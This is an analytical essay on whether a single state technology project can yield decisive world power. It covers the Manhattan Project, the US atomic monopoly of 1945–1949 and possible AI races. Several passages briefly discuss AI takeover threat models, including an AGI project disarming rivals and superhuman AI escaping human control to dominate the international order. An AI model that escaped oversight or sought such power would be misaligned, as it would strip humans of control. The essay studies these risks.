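# Single strategic technology projects and decisive power: historical monopolies, balance between states, and automated research and production

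## What a strategic technology project is and when its advantage is decisive

A strategic technology project is a large effort, run or backed by a state, to obtain a technology that affects military or economic power. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, through which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Americans have since proposed similar efforts in energy and, more recently, in artificial intelligence (AI). The Manhattan Project appeals as a model partly because it was fast and partly because no other country tested an atomic bomb until 1949. Some writers on AI believe that a future project could give its owner a superiority that no rival could ever undo, rather than just a few years as the only holder of a new weapon. How plausible that is depends on how such projects work and on what "decisive" means.

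### The Manhattan Project

Small committees of American scientists had studied uranium since 1939, but the effort to build a weapon dates from 1942. Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* puts all US government spending on nuclear fission from 1939 to 1941 at about $15 million. In 1944 the Army spent about $2.5 million a day on the project. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a study for the US Congress, puts the total by the end of 1946 at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In its most expensive year the project accounted for 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the same share of GDP would be about $122 billion today. The B-29 bomber programme cost more than the Manhattan Project, at about $3 billion in wartime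 dollars.

The Manhattan Project cost far more than its planners expected. Stine cites an early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, about a fifteenth of the final cost. The Federation of American Scientists describes the overrun as fivefold. That fits a later estimate from the end of 1942, when Roosevelt's science advisers were recommending an effort of about $400 million.

Most accounts of the Manhattan Project's workforce give the peak figure. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's personnel records and found a peak of 125,310 employees in June 1944. But turnover was high (about 20 percent a month among construction crews at Hanford, in Washington state), and he estimates that 485,000 people, or roughly one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs,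 accounted for a couple of thousand of the peak workforce at most.

Nearly everyone else built or ran factories. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, plants separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb can use, from the common form. Reactors at Hanford made plutonium, the alternative bomb material. Oak Ridge took 63 percent of the money, and several hundred smaller sites, including more than two dozen universities, supported the three main ones. Sources disagree about how much electricity Oak Ridge used. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, puts its share at one-seventh of all the power produced in the nation, while Wellerstein's figure is about 1 percent. Because these estimates differ so much, electricity is a poor measure of the project's size.

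Private firms did most of the Manhattan Project's industrial work. For the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Stone & Webster handled design and construction, Tennessee Eastman agreed to operate it, and Westinghouse, Allis-Chalmers and General Electric made equipment. DuPont took on plutonium after warning that mass production by 1945 was unlikely. Since nobody knew which process would work, the project built full-scale plants for competing processes without building pilot plants first. When copper for the magnets ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury.

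Very few people controlled the Manhattan Project. Under Roosevelt, a small Top Policy Group of senior officials and science advisers kept broad authority over policy, according to the Nuclear Museum. A Military Policy Committee reported to this group and had one representative each from the Army, the Navy and the civilian office for wartime research. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran everything below that. Congress was barely involved. In February 1944, its leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" for a project they knew almost nothing about.

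Wellerstein thinks this thin oversight is a large part of why the bomb was built at all. He argues that if more people had been involved in the decision, the programme would probably have started later or never. The German army reviewed the question in early 1942 and judged a nuclear weapon feasible, but declined to fund one because of the cost, the risk and the time it would take. For the most part, the United States had no competitor, although its leaders believed they were in a race.

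### Four forms of project

The US government funded the Manhattan Project, set its priorities and imposed its secrecy, while companies supplied much of the labour. Other arrangements are possible, and they differ mainly in who can redirect the work once it succeeds.

In a state-run project, such as the Soviet bomb programme, the government owns the plant and employs the people directly. Wellerstein reports estimates that the Soviet programme had about 600,000 workers, a share of the population close to that of the American project, and suspects that fewer of them could quit. In a state-funded project that works through contractors, like the American one, the government keeps ownership and direction but uses private industry's engineers and managers. This makes the project faster and also leaves the knowledge in firms that outlast it.

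A chartered company is a business to which a state grants special legal rights, often a monopoly. The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, eventually fielded its own armies. A more limited example is Comsat, the privately owned satellite corporation that Congress authorised in 1962. Investors in a chartered company carry much of the cost, and the charter sets the terms on which the state can intervene. Finally, a private firm with state backing chooses its own project, raises its own capital and owns the result, while the government helps with contracts, permits, protection from foreign competitors or light regulation.

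These forms can change quickly under pressure. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as closer to work in progress, discusses the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Forethought expects the company's government to step in once officials see what the company has. The project would then become a government one, set up in haste.

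### Who can do it, and who can make others comply

That prediction depends on the difference between concentration of capability (who can do something) and concentration of power (who can make others comply). Discussions of "winning" a technology race often blur the two.

In the Manhattan Project, different people held the capability to make a bomb and the power over it. The capability was spread across hundreds of sites and half a million people, many of whom learned what they had been making from the radio after Hiroshima. The president and a handful of officials controlled the bomb. DuPont knew more about producing plutonium than any government ministry, but it could not have given orders to any foreign government. Forethought makes the same point about an AI company, whose government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does, and can seize it or threaten to.

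A much more capable state can also fail to make people abroad comply. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the United States did not get the political outcome it wanted. (Iraq fits less well than the other two, since the invasion did remove the government.) He gives a more extreme example in North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use stone-age tools and have repelled attempts at contact. No modern state imposes its will there, despite the enormous gap in technology.

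North Sentinel Island is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that a strong state may decline to use its strength. India could quickly occupy the island by force. Outsiders hold back because killing the islanders would be wrong and would bring no benefit, and Mateusz concedes that the lack of self-interested gain matters. Vietnam and Afghanistan are better evidence that a strong state can try hard and fail.

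### Decisive strategic advantage

A project or state has what is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technological and other advantages are great enough "to achieve complete world domination". The term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and the definition is from a passage in his *Superintelligence* (2014) that Mateusz quotes.

This is a very high bar because the domination has to be complete. A state that could defeat every rival but one does not qualify, nor does a state that could defeat them all only by accepting its own ruin, at least on any reading of "domination" that a government would care about. The advantages need not all be technological, so factories, allies and geography count. The holder also needs only the ability to dominate, even if it never uses it.

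Several lesser advantages have similar names. A capability monopoly is a period in which only one actor has a given capability, whatever that capability is worth. A first-mover advantage is a gain from being first, such as experience, customers or the chance to set standards, and it may fade as others arrive. Ordinary military superiority means that a state would probably win a war. Mateusz describes an intermediate case in which the United States could be confident of eventually defeating a whole coalition of rivals but would still suffer sizeable losses. Such a state could bargain hard with its rivals but could not dictate terms to them.

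Mateusz treats the language of well-known advocates as equivalent to Bostrom's, including the "robust military superiority" of Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and the "decisive economic and military advantage" of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The equivalence seems doubtful for Amodei's phrase at least, because a coalition could have robust military superiority over a rival that could still refuse its demands, if the rival kept enough nuclear missiles to destroy the coalition's cities. The policy research organisation RAND uses a separate term, decisive economic advantage, for a situation in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower cannot restore the balance.

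Mateusz's most useful distinction is between two claims that people conflate. The first is that some AI technology could in principle give a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that the United States can gain that advantage under present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, but a government needs the second to justify staking a national programme on the idea.

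### Five premises from a project to dominance

Advocates rarely state every step in the argument from "our project finishes first" to "our country dominates." A reasonably complete version needs five premises.

1. One project reaches the technology before anyone else.
2. Its lead lasts longer than rivals need to copy, steal or reinvent the technology.
3. Within that time, the holder can produce and deploy the technology at scale.
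4. Rivals cannot offset the result by alliance, sabotage or deterrence.
5. The holder is willing and able to use its advantage to make others comply.

Forethought gives the boldest version of the AI argument. The first project to build AGI chooses the system's goals. If AI then improves AI fast enough, the project soon has systems far beyond human ability, and unless others check it quickly, it holds a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought imagines such a project automating over 99 percent of the economy, rapidly raising its own army and disarming every other military without bloodshed. It rightly calls this speculative, but the scenario touches on every premise of the argument and shows how much the conclusion depends on how quickly others can check the project.

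The first premise is usually the least controversial, since somebody normally develops a technology first. But the reason for their lead can still matter. The United States built the bomb first partly because Germany had chosen not to compete and Britain could not afford to, and a future leader may face rivals that are willing and able to compete.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI advantage short-lived. Forethought argues that a lead will last if progress is fast, continues for a long time and does not depend on suppliers outside the project. Nobody yet knows whether progress will meet these conditions.

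The Manhattan Project is most instructive on the third premise. Its physicists had the main ideas for a bomb by 1942, and most of the money and labour then went into producing enough material for a few bombs. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make a similar point about AI, that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. A believer can reply that sufficiently capable AI would speed up the factories too, but that further claim needs its own evidence.

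Deterrence is the hardest obstacle under the fourth. Some analysts worry that AI could find and destroy hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. But the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superhuman AI would struggle to overcome them. Forethought suggests that rivals could also threaten war, or withhold components that chip factories need, until the leader shares its AI. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be less exposed to such pressure than a single country.

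The last premise is that the state is both willing and able to use its advantage. A democracy with an overwhelming advantage might refuse to use it because every way of using it would be monstrous, so Mateusz asks what a state could impose at an "acceptable moral cost". With AI, ability includes control over the technology itself. Rendall and colleagues warn that if superhuman AI escapes human control, the AI may end up on top of the international order. The state that built it would then meet the first four premises but not the last.

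The conclusion requires all five premises to hold. If each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 33 percent likely (0.8⁵). The premises also affect one another. A longer lead leaves more time to build factories, which makes the third premise more likely, but a long and visible build-up gives rivals time and reason to attack, which makes the fourth less likely. Very rapid AI progress would make most of the premises more likely, which is why so much of the debate is about its speed.

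The argument concerns only whether being first is enough for a project to become dominant. It does not imply that the first project must end up dominant. A latecomer with more factories could overtake it.

### A perfect weapon in two copies

Suppose one state alone has a weapon that destroys any single target with certainty and that no defence can stop. The definition still excludes this case if the state has only two copies and cannot make more.

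A country with the only two copies of a weapon clearly has a capability monopoly. It may also have a strong bargaining position in a dispute with one neighbour over a province, because the neighbour's leaders would fear being the target. But it cannot dominate the world. Ten rivals acting together would know that it can hurt only two of them, and that after the second strike it would have many enemies and no special advantage. Each use also weakens the threat, so the weapon is poorly suited to ruling other countries.

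Now suppose the state makes *r* new copies a month, and its rivals need *L* months to copy the weapon or find a counter to it. Before then, the state can use at most 2 + *rL* copies. If breaking all resistance means destroying *N* targets, 2 + *rL* must be at least *N*. If *r* is zero, even a century's lead does not help. With three copies a month and a four-year lead, the state gets 146. Whether that is enough depends on *N*, which the rivals can raise by dispersing their forces. The formula also overstates the state's advantage, since it assumes that no one else acts while the stock grows.

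Two copies of a weapon would be enough if a single use disabled every rival's arsenal at once, because *N* would then be one. Whether a stock is enough depends on its size relative to the number of things it has to overcome.

The Manhattan Project came close to this case. By the summer of 1945 it had barely managed to produce three bombs. It tested one in New Mexico, and the Army dropped the other two on Japan, which surrendered days later. Japan was already losing the war to conventional forces, so the bombs added to a superiority that already existed. Gosling records that in 1942 the American military thought winning the war would take more than one bomb.

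### The AI terms

Some people expect the third premise to be easier to satisfy with AI because software is easier to copy than a bomb. A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a file of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the file, whether the owner or a thief, can copy it at almost no cost. Running the copies takes computing power, or compute, which includes specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. Compute, which comes out of factories, is therefore something like the *r* of the previous example.

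Definitions of AGI differ in the level of ability they require. Rendall and colleagues require it to perform most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans, a higher standard than matching a skilled worker. The difference affects forecasts and helps explain why a few people maintain that AGI has already arrived. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the estimated chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 was 50%, though Rendall and colleagues note that the estimated dates have since moved much closer. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive work, perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of fieldmice.

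Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI with little or no human labour. If each generation of systems builds a better successor in less time, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid and accelerating progress. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding tools in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this. That is a modest claim, because tools that write code for researchers are still some way from replacing them.

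As of late 2026, private companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The main developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Those in China include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi, and Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models for others to run. Neither government has merged its country's developers into one project, although in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The American companies best fit the description of private firms with state backing. So far, much of that backing has been the Trump administration's promise to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

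## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test, on 16 July 1945, until the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. It also had the world's largest economy and an unrivalled navy and air force, while the Soviet Union, its one serious rival, was still recovering from the German invasion. The United States was therefore well placed to use its monopoly to control other states, but the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from installing client governments across Eastern Europe, rejecting the American plan for controlling atomic energy, blockading the western sectors of Berlin and building its own bomb.

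### A small arsenal that was hard to use

Few people in the American government or armed forces knew how many bombs the country had, and published counts still differ. Paul Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* uses numbers from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a collection of historical statistics, gives higher numbers for every year. The last column below gives the number of bombs that American war plans called for, from Mark Bell's *The Foundations of a New World Order*.

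| Year | Bombs (*Bulletin* count, in Avey) | Bombs (Gartner) | Bombs called for in war plans (Bell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 34 (plan BROILER) |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 133 (plan TROJAN) |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 220 (plan OFFTACKLE) |

The US government did not release official figures for 1946 to 1961 until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The counts may disagree partly because they were taken in different months, since a stock that more than triples in a year differs greatly between June and December. By either count, the plans of 1947 and 1948 called for more bombs than existed.

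The production plants were in poor shape after the war. General Groves struggled to hold on to the parts of the Manhattan Project that made bomb material, and for a time it seemed that technical trouble would close at least part of the Hanford works. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes President Harry Truman learning the true state of the stockpile in 1947, when a witness remembered him looking "grim and gray". Planners thought that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, but the armed forces lacked the teams to assemble even the few they had.

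These numbers fit the earlier example of the state with two copies of a perfect weapon. The *Bulletin* count implies an average output (*r*) of about 3.5 bombs a month over the four years, and Gartner's count implies nearly five. The planners put *N* at 400. By Gartner's count, the stockpile was 369 in 1950 and passed 400 in 1951, after the monopoly had ended.

Delivery was also a problem. Until mid-1948 only the B-29 bomber could carry an atomic bomb, and Avey puts the number of suitable aircraft at 30 to 35, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico. They could not reach Soviet targets from the United States, so they would first have had to move to bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 the assembly teams could prepare two a day. At that rate, preparing the 133 bombs of plan TROJAN would have taken more than two months.

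The crews also aimed poorly. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target. Over 303 runs, half the simulated bombs missed by more than 10,100 feet, or nearly two miles, which is too far for a Hiroshima-size bomb to destroy the target.

### The Harmon report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. They assigned the question to a committee of six officers led by Air Force Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. The Harmon report of May 1949 was the first systematic attempt to estimate the damage and judge whether it would decide a war.

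*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, was based on plan TROJAN, which called for attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. Their instructions excluded the chance that bombers would fail to get through, so they assumed that every planned bomb reached its target area. They also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, although LeMay's crews had recently achieved less than a third of that accuracy.

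On these generous assumptions, the committee expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall temporarily by 30 to 40 percent. As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be casualties, out of 28 million living in the target cities. The offensive would not by itself make the Soviet government capitulate or seriously weaken its hold on the population. It would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had been telling them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight.

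The committee also concluded that the bombing would not seriously impair the Red Army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It expected oil refining to suffer more than any other industry. Later, as fuel ran short, the army would lose mobility and the air force would have to cut back its operations.

The Joint Chiefs accepted most of this. They called the psychological findings "informed opinions" on a controversial matter, which seems fair, since only Japan had come under atomic attack, and it was already close to defeat. The committee still considered atomic attack the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war machine, and recommended every reasonable effort to deliver as many bombs as possible.

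American planners therefore expected a long war. Allied troops would retreat from the continent to Britain and the area around Cairo and Suez, bombers would wear down Soviet industry, and the United States would build a new army to retake Europe. Avey points out that an atomic campaign before 1949 would have done no more damage than the German invasion of 1941, which the Soviet Union had survived. American leaders were confident of eventually winning, so the United States had ordinary military superiority, but they expected to lose Western Europe for some years first.

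### Bargaining with the bomb

Several American leaders expected the bomb to help them in negotiations. James Byrnes, who became Truman's Secretary of State in July 1945, thought it might let the United States "dictate our own terms" at the end of the war and make the Russians "more manageable" over Eastern Europe. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, compared the American position to a royal straight flush.

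The first results were mixed. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, and Truman refused. By the end of the month the Soviet military had forbidden its ships and planes to head for Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. But when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London in September, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took a hard line to show that the bomb did not intimidate his government. The meeting ended without agreement, and Eastern Europe stayed under Soviet control.

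In 1946 Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date, then left within about two months after Iran appealed to the United States and the United Nations. Truman claimed after leaving office that a threat to use the bomb had forced them out. His claim is weak evidence because he was a politician recalling his own success, and the United States had only about ten bombs at the time. The Soviet government also had an oil agreement with Iran, which may have made leaving easier, though Iran later broke it.

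### The Baruch Plan

The United States made its most ambitious use of the monopoly when it offered to give it up. A month after Hiroshima, Stimson advised Truman that keeping the bomb as an Anglo-American possession would almost certainly start a secret arms race "of a rather desperate character". The nuclear physicist Frank von Hippel describes this episode in his 2010 American Scientist review of *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Michael Gordin's history of the monopoly. Gordin is sure that Republicans in Congress would have "eaten the President alive" if Truman had offered to share atomic secrets.

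In 1946 a group under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, soon to be the first head of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own all the world's nuclear material and control dangerous activities such as uranium mining and the separation of bomb material. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom conservative senators trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Acheson and Lilienthal thought him unqualified. Baruch's changes made the plan easier for the Soviet government to refuse. The best known change prevented the great powers from vetoing the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

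The order of the steps mattered at least as much. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* says that under the plan, the United States would scrap its bombs after the international agency was successfully established. Until then, other countries would have given up their own programmes while the Americans kept their arsenal. Molotov said the plan was designed to secure "a veiled monopoly" for the United States. He had propaganda reasons for saying so, but the phrase was a roughly accurate description of the transition period.

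Von Hippel puts some of the blame for the failure of the American plan for international control on Baruch. A more tactful envoy might have prolonged the negotiations but probably would not have secured Soviet agreement, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had little reason to stop it while the United States was ahead. The Soviet government's own proposals to ban the bomb in turn favoured the Soviet Union, which did not yet have any atomic weapons to give up.

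### The Berlin blockade

The largest confrontation of the period came in 1948. The United States, Britain and France occupied western Germany and the western sectors of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone. In June they agreed to set up a West German state and announced a new currency for their zones. On 24 June the Soviet Union cut the last road, rail and river links between the western zones and Berlin.

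The Berlin blockade is hard to explain if a monopoly on the bomb should keep rivals quiet. The Soviet bomb was about a year away, and Stalin could have waited for it. Avey argues that Stalin thought waiting would be worse. His greatest fear in Europe was a revived West Germany inside an American bloc, and the new state would already exist by the time he had a bomb.

The Soviet Union enforced the blockade cautiously, though. It did not shoot at the aircraft that supplied the city or jam their radar, and its officers continued to work with Western officials at the centre that managed the air routes. Legal and illegal trade continued between western Berlin and the surrounding Soviet zone. Soviet forces in Germany made no preparations for an attack. Western aircraft made more than 200,000 flights over eleven months. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade in return for little more than another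 meeting of foreign ministers, and the creation of the West German state went ahead.

During the Berlin crisis, the United States sent 60 B-29s to Britain and described them as able to carry atomic bombs. The planes could not carry them, and Soviet leaders probably knew this. In October the Joint Chiefs concluded that war over Berlin would be unwise and urged the government to consider leaving the city. The United States was thus looking for ways to avoid war even with its atomic monopoly, and much of the credit for the outcome belongs to the airlift, which worked far better than officials on either side had expected.

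### Caution in Moscow, ambition in Washington

Avey argues that Soviet leaders confronted the United States despite fearing the bomb, but that this fear shaped how they did it. The stronger a non-nuclear state's conventional forces are, the more its opponent has to gain from using nuclear weapons in a war. A non-nuclear state with strong conventional forces should therefore keep its disputes small and avoid threatening its opponent's vital interests, as the Soviet Union did in Berlin.

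There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared the bomb. Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs were "meant to frighten those with weak nerves", but in private he called the bomb a "powerful thing", and in 1950 he said that even a few could destroy Moscow. Andrei Gromyko, a senior Soviet diplomat, recalled that the General Staff worried about what 10 or 15 bombs could do to the main cities. On 30 June 1948, days into the Berlin blockade and before any B-29s had reached Britain, the Soviet leadership approved new anti-aircraft forces, with most attention to defending Moscow.

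The evidence that fear of the bomb shaped particular Soviet decisions is weaker, as Avey admits. Few Soviet documents are available, and he has found no direct evidence that Stalin considered a possible atomic response when he planned the Berlin blockade. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to avoid war, since it had just lived through the German invasion and its opponent had a much larger economy. The bomb probably added to Soviet caution, but nobody can say by how much.

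Bell argues that the bomb allowed the United States to take on new commitments abroad while it sent its army home. The armed forces shrank from over 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and military spending fell by a factor of about six. The United States had only two divisions in West Germany, mostly on occupation duty, while the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions in total. Yet in these years the United States promised support to Greece and Turkey, began funding Western Europe's recovery through the Marshall Plan, and in April 1949 signed the North Atlantic Treaty with eleven other countries.

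In 1947 James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, told a Senate committee that spending less on the military than its leaders thought necessary was a "calculated risk". He said that American sea power, industry and exclusive possession of the atomic bomb did much to offset that risk, and he called the time before another country could attack with such weapons "our years of opportunity". In Bell's view, the United States without the bomb would have had to choose between keeping a large army and giving up its new position in the world.

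Bell acknowledges that the United States became the strongest state in the world just as it got the bomb, so some of this expansion would have happened anyway. American officials had begun planning a network of overseas bases in 1943. Many of the alliances he lists, including those with Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, also date from the 1950s, after the monopoly had ended. These alliances support the claim that having the bomb made it easier to protect allies, but they are not evidence about the value of being the only country to have it.

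Avey's and Bell's accounts are mostly compatible. In both, the bomb helped the United States defend places the Red Army had not taken but did not dislodge the Red Army from places it already held. Avey quotes the historian David Holloway, who concluded that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union "more restrained in its use of force" but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. Conceding under threat invites further threats, so the monopoly gave Stalin a reason to be stubborn in negotiations even while he avoided war.

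### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet physicists had worked on fission during the war, but the fighting left little money for a project that might never succeed. Stalin committed to the project after Hiroshima, telling his scientists, "Build the bomb. It will remove the great danger from us." The first Soviet test followed four years later. According to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the Manhattan Project had taken about three and a half years, and no country has been faster since.

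Gordin thinks Stalin's power to command resources made the largest difference to the Soviet bomb project. The Soviet Union had damaged heavy industry, an impoverished population and very little uranium, but Stalin could put the bomb ahead of all civilian needs without having to fear unrest. He could also strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe, bring in German specialists and send prospectors across Central Asia.

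Spies helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. The best known is Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and later headed theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. He gave the Soviet Union details of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. Brown thinks this largely explains how the Soviet Union could test such a bomb in 1949. Another spy, Donald Maclean, handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948.

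The US government also made a good deal of information public. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth report left out the design of the bomb and most of the engineering, but it described the main ways of separating uranium and making plutonium. Readers could learn that these methods worked, which lowered the risk of spending years and a lot of scarce money on one that would fail. A Russian translation soon followed.

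How much time all this information saved is uncertain. If Gordin is right that factories and uranium held the Soviet project back more than physics did, Fuchs sped up the design work, which was not the slowest part. The Soviets still had to build the reactors and find the ore, but his information would have spared the designers some false starts.

### Forecasts of the monopoly's length

Almost all American officials overestimated how long the atomic monopoly would last. Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, estimated in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need about ten years to build a bomb. In October he told the House of Representatives that a major power would need five to twenty years, and in November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty, "more likely the latter". The physicist Leo Szilard estimated six years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946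 that it would take about five, which meant 1951.

American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic test did not improve as the test approached. In September 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb eleven months after that forecast, in August 1949. Arthur Compton, who had run one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970.

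Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of the time the Soviets would need to build a bomb, and to be further from the truth. Groves, for instance, knew that he controlled nearly all the known uranium, while most outside commentators did not know this. He also thought little of Soviet engineers. The physicists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and respected them, so they gave shorter estimates. But Gordin does not think they understood the problem better. The obstacles that slowed the Soviet project were the industrial ones Groves had named, but he wrongly judged a dictatorship's capacity by what an economy could do under normal conditions.

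The forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb". Some meant understanding the science, others a first test or a usable stockpile. People could therefore agree on "five years" for quite different reasons, which sounded like a consensus. Some of them were still saying five years in 1948. Interests also influenced the forecasts. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which had reason to fear becoming obsolete, expected it later.

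The forecasts probably made a small arsenal easier to accept, because a state that expects its monopoly to last ten or twenty years has less reason to hurry than one that knows it has four. Some officials still treated the time as short, as Forrestal's remark suggests, and domestic politics limited military spending in any case.

### Cornering uranium

Predictions of a long American monopoly depended partly on an effort to deny the Soviet Union uranium. During the war, the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium through exclusive contracts. The trust gained control of 97 percent of the known supply, most of it in the Belgian Congo.

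This apparent near-total monopoly covered only known uranium deposits. Before the war, uranium had few uses beyond making a yellow pigment, so nobody had looked very hard for it. Once it became the most valuable strategic material in the world, prospectors discovered that it is fairly common. Von Hippel argues in American Scientist that controlling natural uranium cannot limit the spread of the bomb at all, because uranium is everywhere, even in seawater.

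His objection is right about the long run. Over a few years, though, a country is limited to the ore it can mine, and Gordin finds that the shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project. The trust probably gained the United States some time, but not the fifteen or twenty years that Groves had hoped for, because the shortage gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to search for more uranium.

### Britain's exclusion

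The American monopoly also led an ally, Britain, to build its own bomb. Britain had been the first country to decide to acquire one, in 1941, after a committee of scientists reported that it was feasible. Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British showed little interest because they thought they were ahead. A year later they lacked the steel and skilled workers for a pilot plant, and by then the Americans were reluctant to let them join the American project.

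The United States and Britain resumed their atomic cooperation in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement. They pooled their work, and each promised not to use the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed to continue collaborating after the war, but Roosevelt never told anyone in his government. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The act restricted the sharing of both civilian and military atomic information and allowed the death penalty for disclosing it. The United States regarded the act as superseding the wartime agreements.

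In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The main economic ministers, who might have objected to the cost, were not at the meeting. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". He also wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Britain first tested a bomb in October 1952.

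Although Britain had no reason to fear an American attack, its leaders wanted influence and disliked depending on the decisions of another country, even a friendly one. Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned in 1941 that whoever owned a uranium plant "should be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world". He did not want to be at a neighbour's mercy, however much he trusted him.

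Britain had some leverage over the United States. Under the wartime arrangements it received half the uranium shipped from the Congo, while the growing American programme was critically short of it. After months of talks the two governments agreed that the United States would get more of the ore and Britain would give up its right to be consulted on using the bomb. In return Britain got some technical information. Any prospect of a joint programme ended when Fuchs was exposed as a spy in February 1950. Britain prepared its test alone, and took nearly six years to get from the decision to build a bomb to the explosion, longer than the Soviet project had needed after Hiroshima.

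### Which premises failed

The United States had the bomb before anyone else, so the first of the five premises in the argument from a project to dominance held. The third premise was the earliest to fail, because the United States could not make and deliver enough bombs in time. Even if it had, the fourth premise would have been doubtful, since the Soviet Union could offset the bomb without new technology. American planners believed that the Red Army could overrun most of continental Europe within about six months, and some thought two. The second premise failed on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

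The fifth premise was never fully tested. Truman told Forrestal in 1948 that he prayed he would not have to use the bomb again but would do so if necessary. He was thinking of a war that another country had started. He never seriously pursued attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, although some Americans proposed it.

Someone who believes in decisive technological leads can reply that the United States hardly tried to use its lead. It let its production plants run down, demobilised its army, and would not threaten war to keep its monopoly. A government that had kept up the effort of 1944 and was willing to kill millions of people might have forced the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme.

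The Harmon committee considered only the bombs in plan TROJAN, so its conclusions cannot be extended to an attack with a thousand bombs or to the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952. But more money would not have removed every limit on American production in the 1940s, since the programme was also short of uranium. Even a more ruthless president would have faced the loss of Western Europe, whose industry would then have been available to the Soviet war effort. To avoid that, he would have needed several hundred bombs, and crews who could hit their targets, by about 1948.

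## How long technological leads last

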